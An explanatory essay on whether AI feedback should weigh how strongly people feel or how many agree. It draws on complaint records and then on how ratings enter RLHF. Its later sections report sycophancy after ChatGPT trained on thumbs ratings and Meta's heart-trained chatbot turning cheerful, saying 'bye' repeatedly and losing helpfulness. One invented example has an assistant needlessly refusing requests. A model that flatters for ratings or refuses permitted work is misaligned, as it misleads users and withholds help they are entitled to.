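# Weighing preference intensity against breadth in the feedback that steers AI

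## How volunteered feedback steers AI, and what intensity and breadth mean

Volunteered feedback is what people choose to tell the makers and regulators of AI systems about how those systems behave. It includes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings under a chatbot's answers, reports of harmful output, posts and petitions, and comments to government agencies. Companies use some of it to train models and some to decide which model to release or withdraw, and agencies read it when they write rules. The people who send it disagree, so whoever acts on it has to choose a way to combine it, and different ways give different results.

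Breadth is how many people want something and how many different groups they come from. Preference intensity is how much the outcome matters to each person. An election with one ballot per voter measures breadth but not intensity. People can press a feedback button as often as they like or never, so the total that a developer sees does not directly measure either.

### The channels

The rating button is the feedback channel most users know. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected user feedback. The typical format was a two-way vote, most commonly thumbs up or thumbs down, often followed by a form for details. The products almost always invited complaints, but they invited praise much less often, or in less detail.

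A click on a thumb can hand over more than a vote. ChatGPT's users can opt out of training, but under the policy in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating may still put the entire conversation into the training material. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, keeps a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

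Some products show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that some applications train their models on these choices, while others use them only to compare candidate models. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and the companies train on the user's pick.

Serious problems often have a separate reporting route. Frik and colleagues found products in which legal complaints had their own entry point and took more steps than an ordinary rating. They also asked 13 eBay users to role-play various problems with an AI feature. Some of those given a serious or technical problem skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons at first and looked for a reporting menu or customer support, especially if they thought the buttons only recorded a vote.

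People also give feedback unintentionally in their follow-up messages. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 such messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82 percent did not judge the previous answer and 17 percent judged it negatively, leaving roughly 1 percent that praised it.

People also give feedback outside the product. When OpenAI moved to shut down its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company kept it available for paying customers (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked them for "the feedback (and the passion!)" and said that the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it. He was thanking users for the intensity of their feedback, but the usage figures would measure something closer to breadth. OpenAI (2026) later attributed the feedback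 to "a subset of Plus and Pro users", the subscribers to two of its paid plans. Regulators that propose rules also commonly invite written comments from anyone who wants to send them.

Labs can also get human judgement from paid annotators and representative panels. Paid annotators compare answers under contract, and the lab or its supplier picks them, writes their instructions and sets their workload. Lambert's example of a smaller contract runs for six weeks and costs about half a million dollars. For a representative panel, organisers recruit a group, often by lot, to resemble a whole population. In both cases somebody else decides who speaks and how often, whereas volunteers decide that for themselves.

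### From a judgement to a changed model

The best-known technique for turning such judgements into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers take a language model already trained to answer questions and have it write two or more answers to the same prompt. People say which answer is better. The developers use a large set of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because no person has to judge the new answers, a limited number of human judgements can shape the replies that everybody gets.

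The usual reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of one point gives 73 percent, and a gap of five points gives 99 percent. Developers train the model to produce the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer rather than a pair, so developers who want to use these ratings need a variant, such as a model that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up.

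Human judgements are only part of what steers a present-day model. Lambert describes how material written by other AI models has replaced much of the human feedback, although leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and says their "relative weighting" shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that mixture in the April 2025 update that left ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic, that is, too eager to please. It also consults these ratings when it tries out a new model on a small number of users. Other developers use thumbs ratings less directly. The team behind the chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) judged its models of user ratings too biased to train on directly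 and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

No AI lab is known to have published how its ratings are spread across users, so how much any one user contributes remains unknown.

### Volume, intensity and breadth

An invented example shows how most ratings can favour a preference that only a minority of users hold. A chatbot has 1,000 users. 900 of them mildly like short answers, and 100 badly need long ones, perhaps because they rely on the chatbot to explain legal letters they could not otherwise follow. Over a month, 2 percent of the first group rate one answer each, giving 18 ratings in favour of short answers. Half of the second group rate six answers each, giving 300 in favour of long ones.

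Volume, the raw number of ratings, favours long answers by 300 to 18. Breadth favours short answers by 900 to 100. (Variety matters for breadth as well as headcount: a hundred people from many trades and countries hold a broader preference than a hundred regulars of one online forum.)

Measuring intensity requires a scale. Suppose that a short answer is worth 1 unit more than a long one to each of the 900, and that a long answer is worth 5 units more than a short one to each of the 100. If units can be compared between people, which economists and philosophers dispute, the totals are 900 to 500 and short answers do more good. If a long answer is instead worth 20 units more to each of the 100, the totals are 2,000 to 900 in favour of long answers. The ratings could be identical in both cases, so a developer who sees 300 against 18 cannot tell from those numbers which case is real.

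Asking every user to compare a short answer with a long one would not settle the question either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of what voting theory can offer AI training, show that such comparisons cannot reliably identify the answer with the higher total benefit. If all 1,000 users in the example choose once, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula when one unit counts as one point, short answers win about 65.9 percent of the choices when each minority user has 5 units at stake and about 65.8 percent when each has 20. The result barely changes, even though short answers give the higher total benefit in the first case and long answers do in the second. A person with 5 units at stake already picks the long answer 99 times in 100, so a greater need can add almost nothing to that rate. Halpern and colleagues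 give a starker case, in which a population that does not care at all and a population split evenly between two passionate camps both produce a fifty-fifty result.

### Who speaks

Self-selection means that people decide whether to give feedback, so those who give it may differ from those who don't. The few available measurements suggest that most people give none most of the time. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6 percent. Those ratings fell in about 120 conversations, each belonging to one developer, so at least roughly 250 of the 372 developers rated nothing, even though the sample excluded the lightest users.

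Nam and colleagues attribute this to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work. But the developers did express opinions in their messages to the assistant, where a language model detected negative sentiment in about 7 percent of turns, more than ten times the share that received a thumbs up or down. The 0.6 percent shows how rare explicit ratings can be, but it is a poor guide to ChatGPT or Claude, because professionals busy with an employer's tool may well skip the rating button more readily than people chatting at home.

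Strong feeling is only one reason people rate an AI's answers. Frik and colleagues found rating icons that appeared only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. Some products accepted feedback on their websites but not on phones, and others accepted both positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on phones. Several of the people they interviewed doubted that anyone would read what they sent. A frequent rater may therefore care a great deal, or may just use a desktop computer, have spare time and expect the company to read the feedback.

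Conversely, people with a serious grievance may leave without saying anything. In Nam and colleagues' data, developers whose earlier messages were more negative were somewhat less likely to come back in the following weeks. The correlation was weak (0.15), and people drop a tool for many reasons besides annoyance. Still, people who do quit in frustration give no further feedback, however strongly they feel.

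### A weighting that nobody may have chosen

A developer who adds up ratings is using an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's feedback into one score or decision, even if nobody at the company has discussed it that way. The standard training formula, as Halpern and colleagues set it out, sums an error term over every recorded comparison. Each record holds a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but doesn't identify the person who chose. Someone who supplies 300 records therefore adds 300 times as many terms to the sum as someone who supplies one. A lab can even this out with paid annotators because it sets their workload, but with volunteers the sum weights people by how often they give feedback.

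Halpern and colleagues explain that, under ideal conditions, the formula uses the comparisons to rank answers by their Borda score (named after an eighteenth-century voting rule), which is the average chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that many judges find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. However, the score reflects breadth only among the recorded comparisons. If a few users supplied most of those, an answer can score as a broad compromise while pleasing few people.

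In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) call this "the hidden ballot in the loss function" (the loss function is the error that training tries to reduce). They observe that machine learning systems often combine people's preferences "without explicit normative scrutiny". If the sum is left as it is, talkative people count for more, even if nobody intended that.

Counting people instead of ratings is easy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one of its measures both as a plain average over cases and as an average of each annotator's average, which keeps prolific annotators from dominating. The two versions differed by less than one point in every category. That is reassuring about that dataset, but it is little evidence about ratings from users who decide how much to rate. In the example of the 1,000 users, long answers have 94 percent support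 when counted by rating and 74 percent (50 of 68) when counted by rater. Support among all users is only 10 percent, and counting by rater still overstates it because that method corrects for repeated ratings but not for self-selection.

It also requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic removes the link between a rating and the user's ID before using the rating, which is a sensible way to protect privacy. But unless the records keep some other marker of the account, an analyst cannot tell whether a hundred ratings came from a hundred people or from one.

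We can't tell from the arithmetic whether to act on the 94, 74 or 10 percent figure. If the 100 users really couldn't manage their legal affairs without long answers, limiting them to 10 percent of the influence could do more harm than letting them dominate. If they are simply more persistent, as may be true of the few residents who file most of the noise complaints at some airports, giving them 94 percent lets a small minority control how the chatbot talks to everyone. When should people who care more, or who speak up more, count for more?

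## What complaint records show, and what they hide

AI companies don't publish figures on who sends their feedback, but many public bodies do. Airports, school districts and government offices keep records of complaints, which people volunteer much as they volunteer chatbot ratings, though complaining to a government office usually takes more effort than rating a chatbot's answer. These records make it possible to check how much of the volume comes from a few people, and sometimes whether those who didn't complain disagreed with them.

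### Airport noise

In 2015, Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received 8,760 noise complaints, and two people in one house sent 6,852 of them, almost 19 a day. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) reports such figures for nine large US airports. (NIMBY stands for "not in my back yard".) At Denver, one person who lived 30 miles from the airport sent 3,555 of the 4,870 complaints, or 73 percent, and only 42 households complained. San Francisco's airport received 890,376 complaints from 9,561 callers, an average of 93 each. In October alone, 53 residents of Portola Valley complained 25,259 times. Staff in Seattle stopped transcribing one frequent caller's complaints in full and instead tallied them at the end of each month.

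Concentration, the share of complaints that comes from the few most active complainants, was very high at most of these airports. The nine figures are hard to compare, though, because Dourado and Russell give a full year for some airports and a single striking month for others. At Las Vegas, one person made 98 percent of the calls in September 2015 but 56 percent in August. Complaints were less concentrated at Phoenix, where 1,338 households complained and the 13 that Dourado and Russell single out sent about 16 percent of the total.

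The publisher, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes itself as a source of "market-oriented ideas", and Dourado and Russell argue that strict noise rules hold back cheaper and faster flight. This outlook matters little for their counts, which come from the airports' own records, but it matters more for their concern that a handful of callers have "unduly influenced" noise standards. Their evidence, which they call circumstantial, is that the standards kept getting stricter. They had no data on complaints to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator that sets the standards. The FAA's *Aircraft Noise* (2025) says that complaints sent through its online portal "rarely lead to changes in airspace". That remark is about flight routes, so complaints could still influence aircraft standards, but Dourado and Russell don't show that they do.

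Newer records are similarly lopsided. The FAA's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025* lists 26,390 complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people. The agency classed 168 of those people, or 2.4 percent, as repeat filers and attributed 62 percent of the volume to them. Dallas/Fort Worth drew the most complaints of any airport, with 3,394 from only 8 people, while New York's JFK drew 2,307 from 123 people. One person in nearby Denton, Texas sent 3,387 complaints that year. If all of those were about Dallas/Fort Worth, the other seven people sent one each.

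McCárthaigh (2025), in *One person submitted over 7,000 Dublin Airport noise complaints in one month*, reported that the airport received 70,939 complaints in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, while the average number of people complaining each month fell from 290 to 152. One person sent 7,535 in August, about one every six minutes. Whether discontent seems to have risen or fallen therefore depends on whether one counts complaints or people. The growth did not come only from the most persistent few, since complaints from people outside each month's five most frequent complainants rose by 81 percent.

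### Serial filers who are sometimes right

Nobody can easily check whether an aircraft was too loud for the person underneath it. But officials investigate and rule on complaints about school books and discrimination, and their decisions give some idea of whether the complaints of people who complain often are justified.

The Washington Post (2023) asked more than 150 US school districts for every formal challenge to a school book in the 2021–22 school year and received over 1,000. Eleven people, 6 percent of the challengers, had filed 60 percent of them. One was Jennifer Petersen of Virginia, who read 24,172 pages and wrote 71 challenges. Her district removed at least 35 of the books. Across all the challenges, officials returned 49 percent of the books to the shelves without restriction and permanently removed 16 percent. MPR News (2024) reported that one parent's challenges led a Wisconsin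 district to ban 444 books temporarily.

Petersen's reading is much better evidence of strong feeling than 71 clicks would be, since few people read 24,000 pages about something they hardly care about. It is weaker evidence of how many people agree with her. The number of filers may understate the number of people who agree, because some filed for others. *Just 11 people filed most US school book challenges last year* (The Washington Post, 2023) reports that some of the most prolific filers relied on volunteers from conservative parents' groups. One filer may therefore represent many people, as can one person commenting to a regulator, but the record doesn't show how many. Two people filed most of Florida's roughly 1,100 book complaints, and *Florida schools got hundreds of book complaints* (Hodgson, 2023) found that most of the state's 67 school districts had logged no formal complaint.

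The most extreme case comes from the US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, which investigates discrimination complaints against schools and colleges. Education Week (2023) reported that the office received 18,804 complaints in fiscal year 2022, more than double the previous year's number, and that one person filed 7,339 of them. That person had been filing for years. Catherine Lhamon, who led the office, said in an interview that the person's complaints "are sometimes founded" (quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation, *One Person Filed Thousands Of Civil Rights Complaints In 2022*). If the office had dismissed them all because one person sent them, it would have missed some real violations.

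The complaints also distort the trend. Campus Safety's *Education Department Begins Dismissal of Civil Rights Cases* gives the share that came from the three most active filers in 2016 and 2017, and Clarey, writing for Chalkboard News, reported that one person filed 5,590 complaints of sex discrimination in 2023. Subtracting the most active filers from the yearly totals gives a different history:

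| Fiscal year | All complaints | From the most active filers | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16,720 | about 6,900 (three people) | about 9,900 |
| 2017 | 12,837 | about 3,000 (three people) | about 9,900 |
| 2022 | 18,804 | 7,339 (one person) | 11,465 |
| 2023 | 19,201 | at least 5,590 (one person) | at most 13,611 |

A few prolific filers can create a trend in the total number of complaints or hide one. From 2016 to 2017 the total fell by 23 percent, although complaints from everyone else hardly changed. From 2022 to 2023 the total rose by only 2 percent, while complaints from everyone else may have risen by as much as 19 percent. The totals do matter for workload, because somebody has to deal with every complaint. In the U.S. Department of Education's *Protecting Civil Rights*, officials cited the record numbers and objected that Congress had refused to pay for enough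 investigators.

In 2018 the office began to dismiss some serial filers' cases. Debora Osgood, a lawyer who had worked there for over 25 years, welcomed the change. In her experience, one person could clog a regional office and hold up everyone else's cases. Marcie Lipsitt, a disability-rights advocate in Michigan, had filed more than 2,400 complaints in two years about websites that people with disabilities could not use. "No one even knew about this issue until I started filing," she said in a news report quoted in Daily Kos' *Education Department starts dismissing civil rights cases they deem too burdensome*.

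Lipsitt and the Washington household both made thousands of complaints, but hers covered a long list of schools, universities and libraries, each with its own website to fix. The household's calls were largely about aircraft passing over its home. The number of complaints per person doesn't distinguish someone who repeats one grievance from someone who finds many separate faults.

### What a count is made of

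A simple model shows why the total reveals so little by itself:

expected complaints = people affected × reporting rate × complaints per reporter

The reporting rate is the chance that a person who meets a problem reports it at all. The last factor is the average number of complaints from each person who does. Very different situations can produce the same total, as in these invented cases:

| Situation | People affected | Reporting rate | Complaints per reporter | Total |
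|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread problem that few people report | 300,000 | 1% | 1 | 3,000 |
| Local problem that half the people report | 4,000 | 50% | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| Moderate problem with ten persistent reporters | 10,000 | 0.1% | 300 | 3,000 |

An official who sees only the 3,000 complaints cannot tell whether 4,000 people have the problem or 300,000. Knowing how many people complained helps, because it gives the average number of complaints per person. San Francisco's 890,376 complaints came from 9,561 callers, an average of 93 each. But the official still wouldn't know what share of the people bothered had called, since 9,561 could be half of about 19,000 or 1 percent of about 956,000.

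Preference intensity affects the number of complaints indirectly, through two of the three factors, because people who suffer more are more likely to complain and to keep complaining. Free time, an easy form and the belief that somebody will read the complaint affect the same two factors. An official can therefore use the model to predict the number of complaints from assumptions about people, but can't use it to work out how much people mind from the number of complaints.

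One-click tools can increase the volume of complaints without any change in how strongly people feel. Suppose that aircraft noise bothers 200 residents and the airport takes complaints through a long web form. Ten residents each fill it in twice a month, so the airport receives 20 complaints. Then somebody offers a button that fills in the form automatically. Twenty residents each press it 60 times a month, and the total rises to 1,200, although nobody has become more annoyed. *FAA Study Finds Noise from Airplanes, Helicopters Much More Annoying* (Aratani, 2021), a Washington Post report on the FAA's noise survey, links to another Post story about a real button of this kind. The benefit of the button is that ten residents who found the form too much trouble now take part, so the record represents more people, even though its total is less informative about how strongly they feel.

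A high total may also include complaints that don't match events. The Sacramento Bee's *Someone complained almost 2000 times about Mather Airport noise near Sacramento* (2025) compared some of one person's complaints with a public flight tracker. The tracker showed no aircraft over the area for one complaint. For another, about "extremely loud noise" at 5:03 a.m., it showed only a cargo plane at 36,000 feet over a different community. Trackers can miss aircraft, so these mismatches don't prove that the complaints were false, but they are a reason to check a sample before treating each entry as a separate disturbance.

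Comparisons within a complaint record can be useful even when a few people dominate it. At East Hampton Airport in New York State, a few households filed hundreds or even thousands of complaints. Newsday reported that late-night and early-morning flights drew an average of 3.42 complaints each, compared with 1.12 for daytime flights. If mostly the same people complain about both, their readiness to complain affects both numbers and largely cancels out in the comparison. The difference is therefore decent evidence that night flights bother these people more, although more of them are also at home at night. It doesn't show how many other residents feel the same way.

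### The neighbours who did not call

Finding out about other residents requires asking them, as the FAA did in a survey reported in *Analysis of the Neighborhood Environmental Survey* (Miller, Czech and colleagues, 2021). The researchers selected 20 airports to represent the 95 in the mainland United States that had enough jet traffic and enough people living with the noise. Over a year starting in October 2015, they mailed questionnaires to households around those airports, and just over 10,000 people answered. Two of the airports, Los Angeles and Las Vegas, were also among Dourado and Russell's nine.

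Miller and colleagues asked people how much aircraft noise had bothered, disturbed or annoyed them at home over the past 12 months, on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as "highly annoyed". They hid the survey's purpose by listing aircraft noise as one of 13 possible nuisances, which also included litter, crime and poor public transport, according to the FAA's *Neighborhood Environmental Survey*. They then used radar records of flights to calculate the noise at each address, as an average over day and night that gives night flights extra weight.

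In an FAA survey, nearly two-thirds of people exposed to aircraft noise averaging 65 decibels were highly annoyed. The curve that the US government had relied on since 1992 put that share at 12.3 percent. At 60 decibels, roughly half were highly annoyed (a range of 43.8 to 53.7 percent), compared with 6.5 percent on the old curve, according to Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Releases Long Awaited Study on Noise Annoyance* (2021). Among all respondents, 42 percent were highly annoyed by aircraft noise, compared with 9 to 22 percent for the other nuisances. The 42 percent is not an estimate for everyone who lives near an airport, because the researchers deliberately recruited people at each noise level, including the loudest areas, where few people live.

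Some of the increase since 1992 may come from the way researchers measured annoyance. The older curve drew on surveys from the 1970s and combined aircraft noise with road and rail noise, which people tend to find less annoying at the same level. But European surveys since 2000 have produced results similar to the new American ones, so the wording of one questionnaire is unlikely to explain the high annoyance.

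The survey was also subject to self-selection, since 60 percent of the people it targeted did not respond. Research on airport surveys published by the National Academies found that white residents and people over 50 were over-represented among those who answered. Miller and colleagues checked for bias and found none. More importantly, annoyance about aircraft is the reason people call a complaint line, but it was less likely to determine who answered the survey, because people who opened a questionnaire about the neighbourhood didn't know it was mainly about aircraft.

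These results change what we can conclude from the airport records. Dourado summed up his findings as "We are letting crazy people make our airport noise policy", Quartz reported, and his study with Russell refers to the preferences of a "minuscule minority". A few callers did make far more than their share of the complaints. But in the noisiest neighbourhoods, most people shared their annoyance, even if they didn't complain. The survey doesn't vindicate every caller, since the person 30 miles from Denver's airport may well have lived somewhere much quieter than the areas it covered. It also doesn't settle what the noise rules should be, because people can be highly annoyed by aircraft and still prefer cheap flights to quieter ones.

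The Dublin figures allow a rough estimate of how few annoyed people complain. McCárthaigh cites an official figure of 71,388 residents "highly annoyed" by aircraft noise. The number of complaints that year was almost the same, at 70,939, but only 152 people complained in an average month. Even if all 152 were highly annoyed, only about 1 in 470 highly annoyed residents complained in a typical month.

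### Estimating silence from repeat reports

A survey of 10,000 people is too expensive for a city to run for every problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a way to estimate reporting rates from the reports alone. It studies 311 systems, the phone lines and apps through which residents of many American cities report problems such as fallen branches. Estimating these rates is difficult because a neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or many that nobody reports, and the data contain no record of unreported problems.

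Their solution relies on repeat reports of the same incident, and it works as follows.

1. When somebody reports a damaged tree, the city knows that the problem exists. The researchers start a clock at this first report and leave the report itself out of the count. Every incident in the data has a first report by definition, so counting it would make people look quicker to report than they are.
2. They count how many other people report the same tree before an inspector or work crew arrives, or until a fixed limit, 100 days in the main analysis. They filter out repeats by the same caller wherever the city's records allow it, so that one persistent resident doesn't look like a watchful neighbourhood.
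3. For similar incidents, they add up the further reports and divide by the total time on the clock. The result is the reporting rate per day. (Elsewhere in this account, the reporting rate is a chance per person. Here it measures how quickly reports about one incident arrive from everyone nearby.)
4. If reports arrive at random but at a steady average rate, the average wait between the start of a problem and its first report is 1 divided by that rate.

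In one invented neighbourhood, the city watches 100 damaged trees for an average of 10 days each and receives 200 further reports. Over 1,000 tree-days, that is 0.2 reports per tree per day, which implies an average wait of 5 days before the first report. In a second invented neighbourhood, the city watches 300 damaged trees for the same average time and receives 150 further reports. That is 0.05 per tree per day, which implies an average wait of 20 days. The second neighbourhood has three times as many known problems, but this doesn't raise its estimated rate, because the extra trees add to the tree-days as well as to the number of further reports.

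A city may send an inspector sooner when many people report a tree. The length of the observation period then depends on the reporting behaviour that the researchers want to measure. Liu and colleagues prove that the calculation is still valid as long as the decision to end the period depends on the reporting rate only through the reports already received.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York from mid-2017 to mid-2020, using a statistical model that also accounts for the type of problem, its risk and the condition of the tree. They estimated that a hazardous tree would first be reported after an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan, and a comparable one after 4.3 days in Queens. Damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which people notice less easily, would take 111 days to be reported in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported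 incidents at about three times the rate of residents in parts of Queens.

The raw numbers suggest the opposite, since Queens sent 90,930 requests and Manhattan only 14,702. The average number of reports per incident was also higher in Brooklyn (1.67) than in Manhattan (1.12), although the model estimates that Manhattan's reporting rate is more than twice Brooklyn's. The city inspected Manhattan's trees much sooner, after a median of about 2 days rather than 9, so a second person had less time to report the same tree.

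Neighbourhoods with more residents per square mile, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population reported problems faster, while those with a larger Black population or more adults without a high-school diploma reported them more slowly. The individual associations were modest. For example, a rise of one standard deviation in the white share of a neighbourhood's population went with a reporting rate about 6 percent higher. Density and the Black share of the population had the same associations in Chicago as in New York, but some other characteristics did not.

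Slow reporting adds to the other delays. Including the estimated time before anyone reported them, the city resolved the most dangerous tree problems within about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. To compensate, an agency can send inspectors to places with low reporting rates or give more weight to reports from those places. New York's parks department was considering such changes.

Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, provided a good test because the researchers knew roughly when the damage had occurred. The department received 15,266 requests in a day instead of the usual 200 or so. The researchers sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay and compared each group's average predicted delay with its average actual delay. The correlation was 0.88 for the groups but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore useful for comparing types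 of problem or neighbourhoods, but it can't predict when somebody will report a particular tree.

It also depends on several people running into the same problem independently. Liu and colleagues say it suits potholes and fallen trees but doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat. Even with trees, most incidents received no second report, and the model treats about two-thirds of them as the kind that would never receive one.

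Where there are no repeat reports, complaint data can be checked against inspections that no complaint triggered. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines New York's 311 reports with the city's own ratings of streets, parks and other conditions. For rodents, it leaves out every inspection that followed a report, because those would carry the same reporting bias. According to *Scaling the Queue* (2026), the study drew on more than 9.6 million reports and 1 million inspection ratings and found that higher-income neighbourhoods report problems at higher rates.

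### From complaint lines to rating buttons

Users can rate each chatbot answer with one click, and a low count of thumbs-down ratings is as ambiguous as a low count of 311 complaints. If one group of users gives few, the chatbot may serve them well, or they may have stopped bothering to rate it.

Repeat reports can't usually separate these explanations, because only one person sees most chatbot answers, which makes an error more like bed bugs in a flat than a tree in the street. But when a company releases a new version with a fault that affects many people, it knows when the fault began, much as Liu and colleagues knew when the storm arrived. If it can also tell its users apart, it could measure how long different groups take to report the fault. Nobody is known to have published such a measurement for a chatbot.

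The equivalent of a city inspection is easier to arrange. A developer can have reviewers check a random sample of answers, whether or not users rated them. This would show how often a fault occurs among users who never rate answers. Reviewers can judge whether a calculation is right or a source exists, but they are less able to judge whether an answer was too long for the person who asked. For matters of taste, the developer would have to ask a random sample of users.

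A single thumbs-down is still good evidence that a problem exists if it comes with the conversation, since a reviewer can read it and check. One confirmed case of dangerous medical advice justifies an investigation, even if the person reporting it sends hundreds of other complaints. But the number of such reports is poor evidence of how common the problem is, especially when it is hard for users to notice, as with New York's damaged roots and sewers.

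Suppose that in one month an AI assistant needlessly refuses requests from 10,000 users, and 3 percent of them press thumbs down, giving the developer 300 complaints. In the same month, 50,000 users get a subtly wrong answer about a medicine, but only 0.1 percent notice the error and press thumbs down, giving 50 complaints. A developer who ranks problems by the number of complaints would deal with the refusals first, although the wrong answers reached five times as many people and could do them far more harm.

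## How ratings from a few users enter a model's training

### Who presses the button

When a developer trains a model on ratings, only the people who rate have a say in how it behaves. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that daily users were more likely than others to have pressed thumbs up or thumbs down. The association was weak, at 0.166 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. People who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have sent written comments. Respondents who had never sent feedback most often said they didn't know they could.

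The survey does not represent ChatGPT's users. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited through their own social media accounts, AI forums and a paid survey site, and more than three quarters of the respondents were under 35. About 76 percent had given a thumbs rating, and about half of those said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT. Ratings are much rarer in usage logs from other products. Google's developers rated 0.6 percent of turns in the study by Nam and colleagues. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system reviews research papers. Users voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments they saw, or 2.5 percent. These figures don't strictly conflict with the survey, because a person who rates one answer per visit can still leave most answers unrated. But the survey probably reached unusually keen raters, and Cooper and Zafiroglu couldn't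 check the responses against OpenAI's records.

Users also seem more likely to leave a rating when they feel strongly. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers assistants that talk people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs. Users' ratings averaged 3.44 out of 5 but clustered around 1 and 5, which suggests, according to the study, that people mostly rate after very good or very bad experiences. Outside annotators agreed with one another 80 percent of the time on whether a conversation deserved a good or a bad rating, but with the users only 61 percent of the time. Some of that difference may be noise, and some may come from things only the user knew, such as how the dish turned out.

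No known published figure shows how any chatbot's ratings divide among its users. The paper-reviewing website's visitors were anonymous, so its 690 votes could have come from 600 people or from 60. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude, by far the largest such sample described here, but counted conversations rather than people. It also raises the possibility that the mix of raters changes over time. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have reason to complain about them, so emotional conversations could make up more of the ratings even if they are no more common among users.

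The closest published figures are for forum posts. *Voices from the Frontier* (2024) reports that on OpenAI's developer forum, the 75 users with the highest status wrote 25,403 posts, an average of 339 each, while the 26,998 users with the lowest status wrote 37,156, or about 1.4 each. The forum awards status partly for participation, which explains some of this gap, and writing a post takes more effort than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Still, the posts give users' views on an AI company's products, and a small group wrote a large share of them, much as in complaint records.

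### How Meta trained a chatbot on hearts

The most detailed public account of training on users' reactions is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

1. People using the Meta AI chatbot could hold a finger on an answer and add a heart. About 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages received one.
2. The team compared hearts with thumbs ratings and chose hearts, because they went together most closely with people coming back. A heart rate 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day went with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. For thumbs up, the figure was 5 percent.
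3. The team assembled a million examples, each with an answer and the conversation before it, and marked whether the answer had received a heart. An ordinary sample of that size would contain about 1,000 hearts. The team raised the number to 100,000, or 10 percent, to give the reward model enough positive examples.
4. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart.
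5. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on the judgements of expert annotators. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.
6. During training, the language model wrote four answers to a prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team used the best-scoring answer to update the language model.
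7. Finally, they assigned real users at random to the three versions and counted the hearts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

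Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every answer's score would leave the ranking unchanged but shrink the percentages. The difference of 0.25 points between the baseline and aggressive versions is more informative. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it means that on a typical prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time, which is a real but modest loss.

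The spread of "bye" shows how training can exaggerate a small pattern in the ratings. People often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The aggressive version then used the word almost four times as often as the baseline, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed something unclear. Step 6 helps explain this because it selects the best-scoring of the four answers, however small its lead, so a slight advantage can decide the outcome many thousands of times. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and such questions tend to keep a conversation going.

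Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had also supplied many of the hearts in the training data. In general, the new versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Someone who wanted help with a tax form had probably contributed few hearts, but may have received more cheerful responses too.

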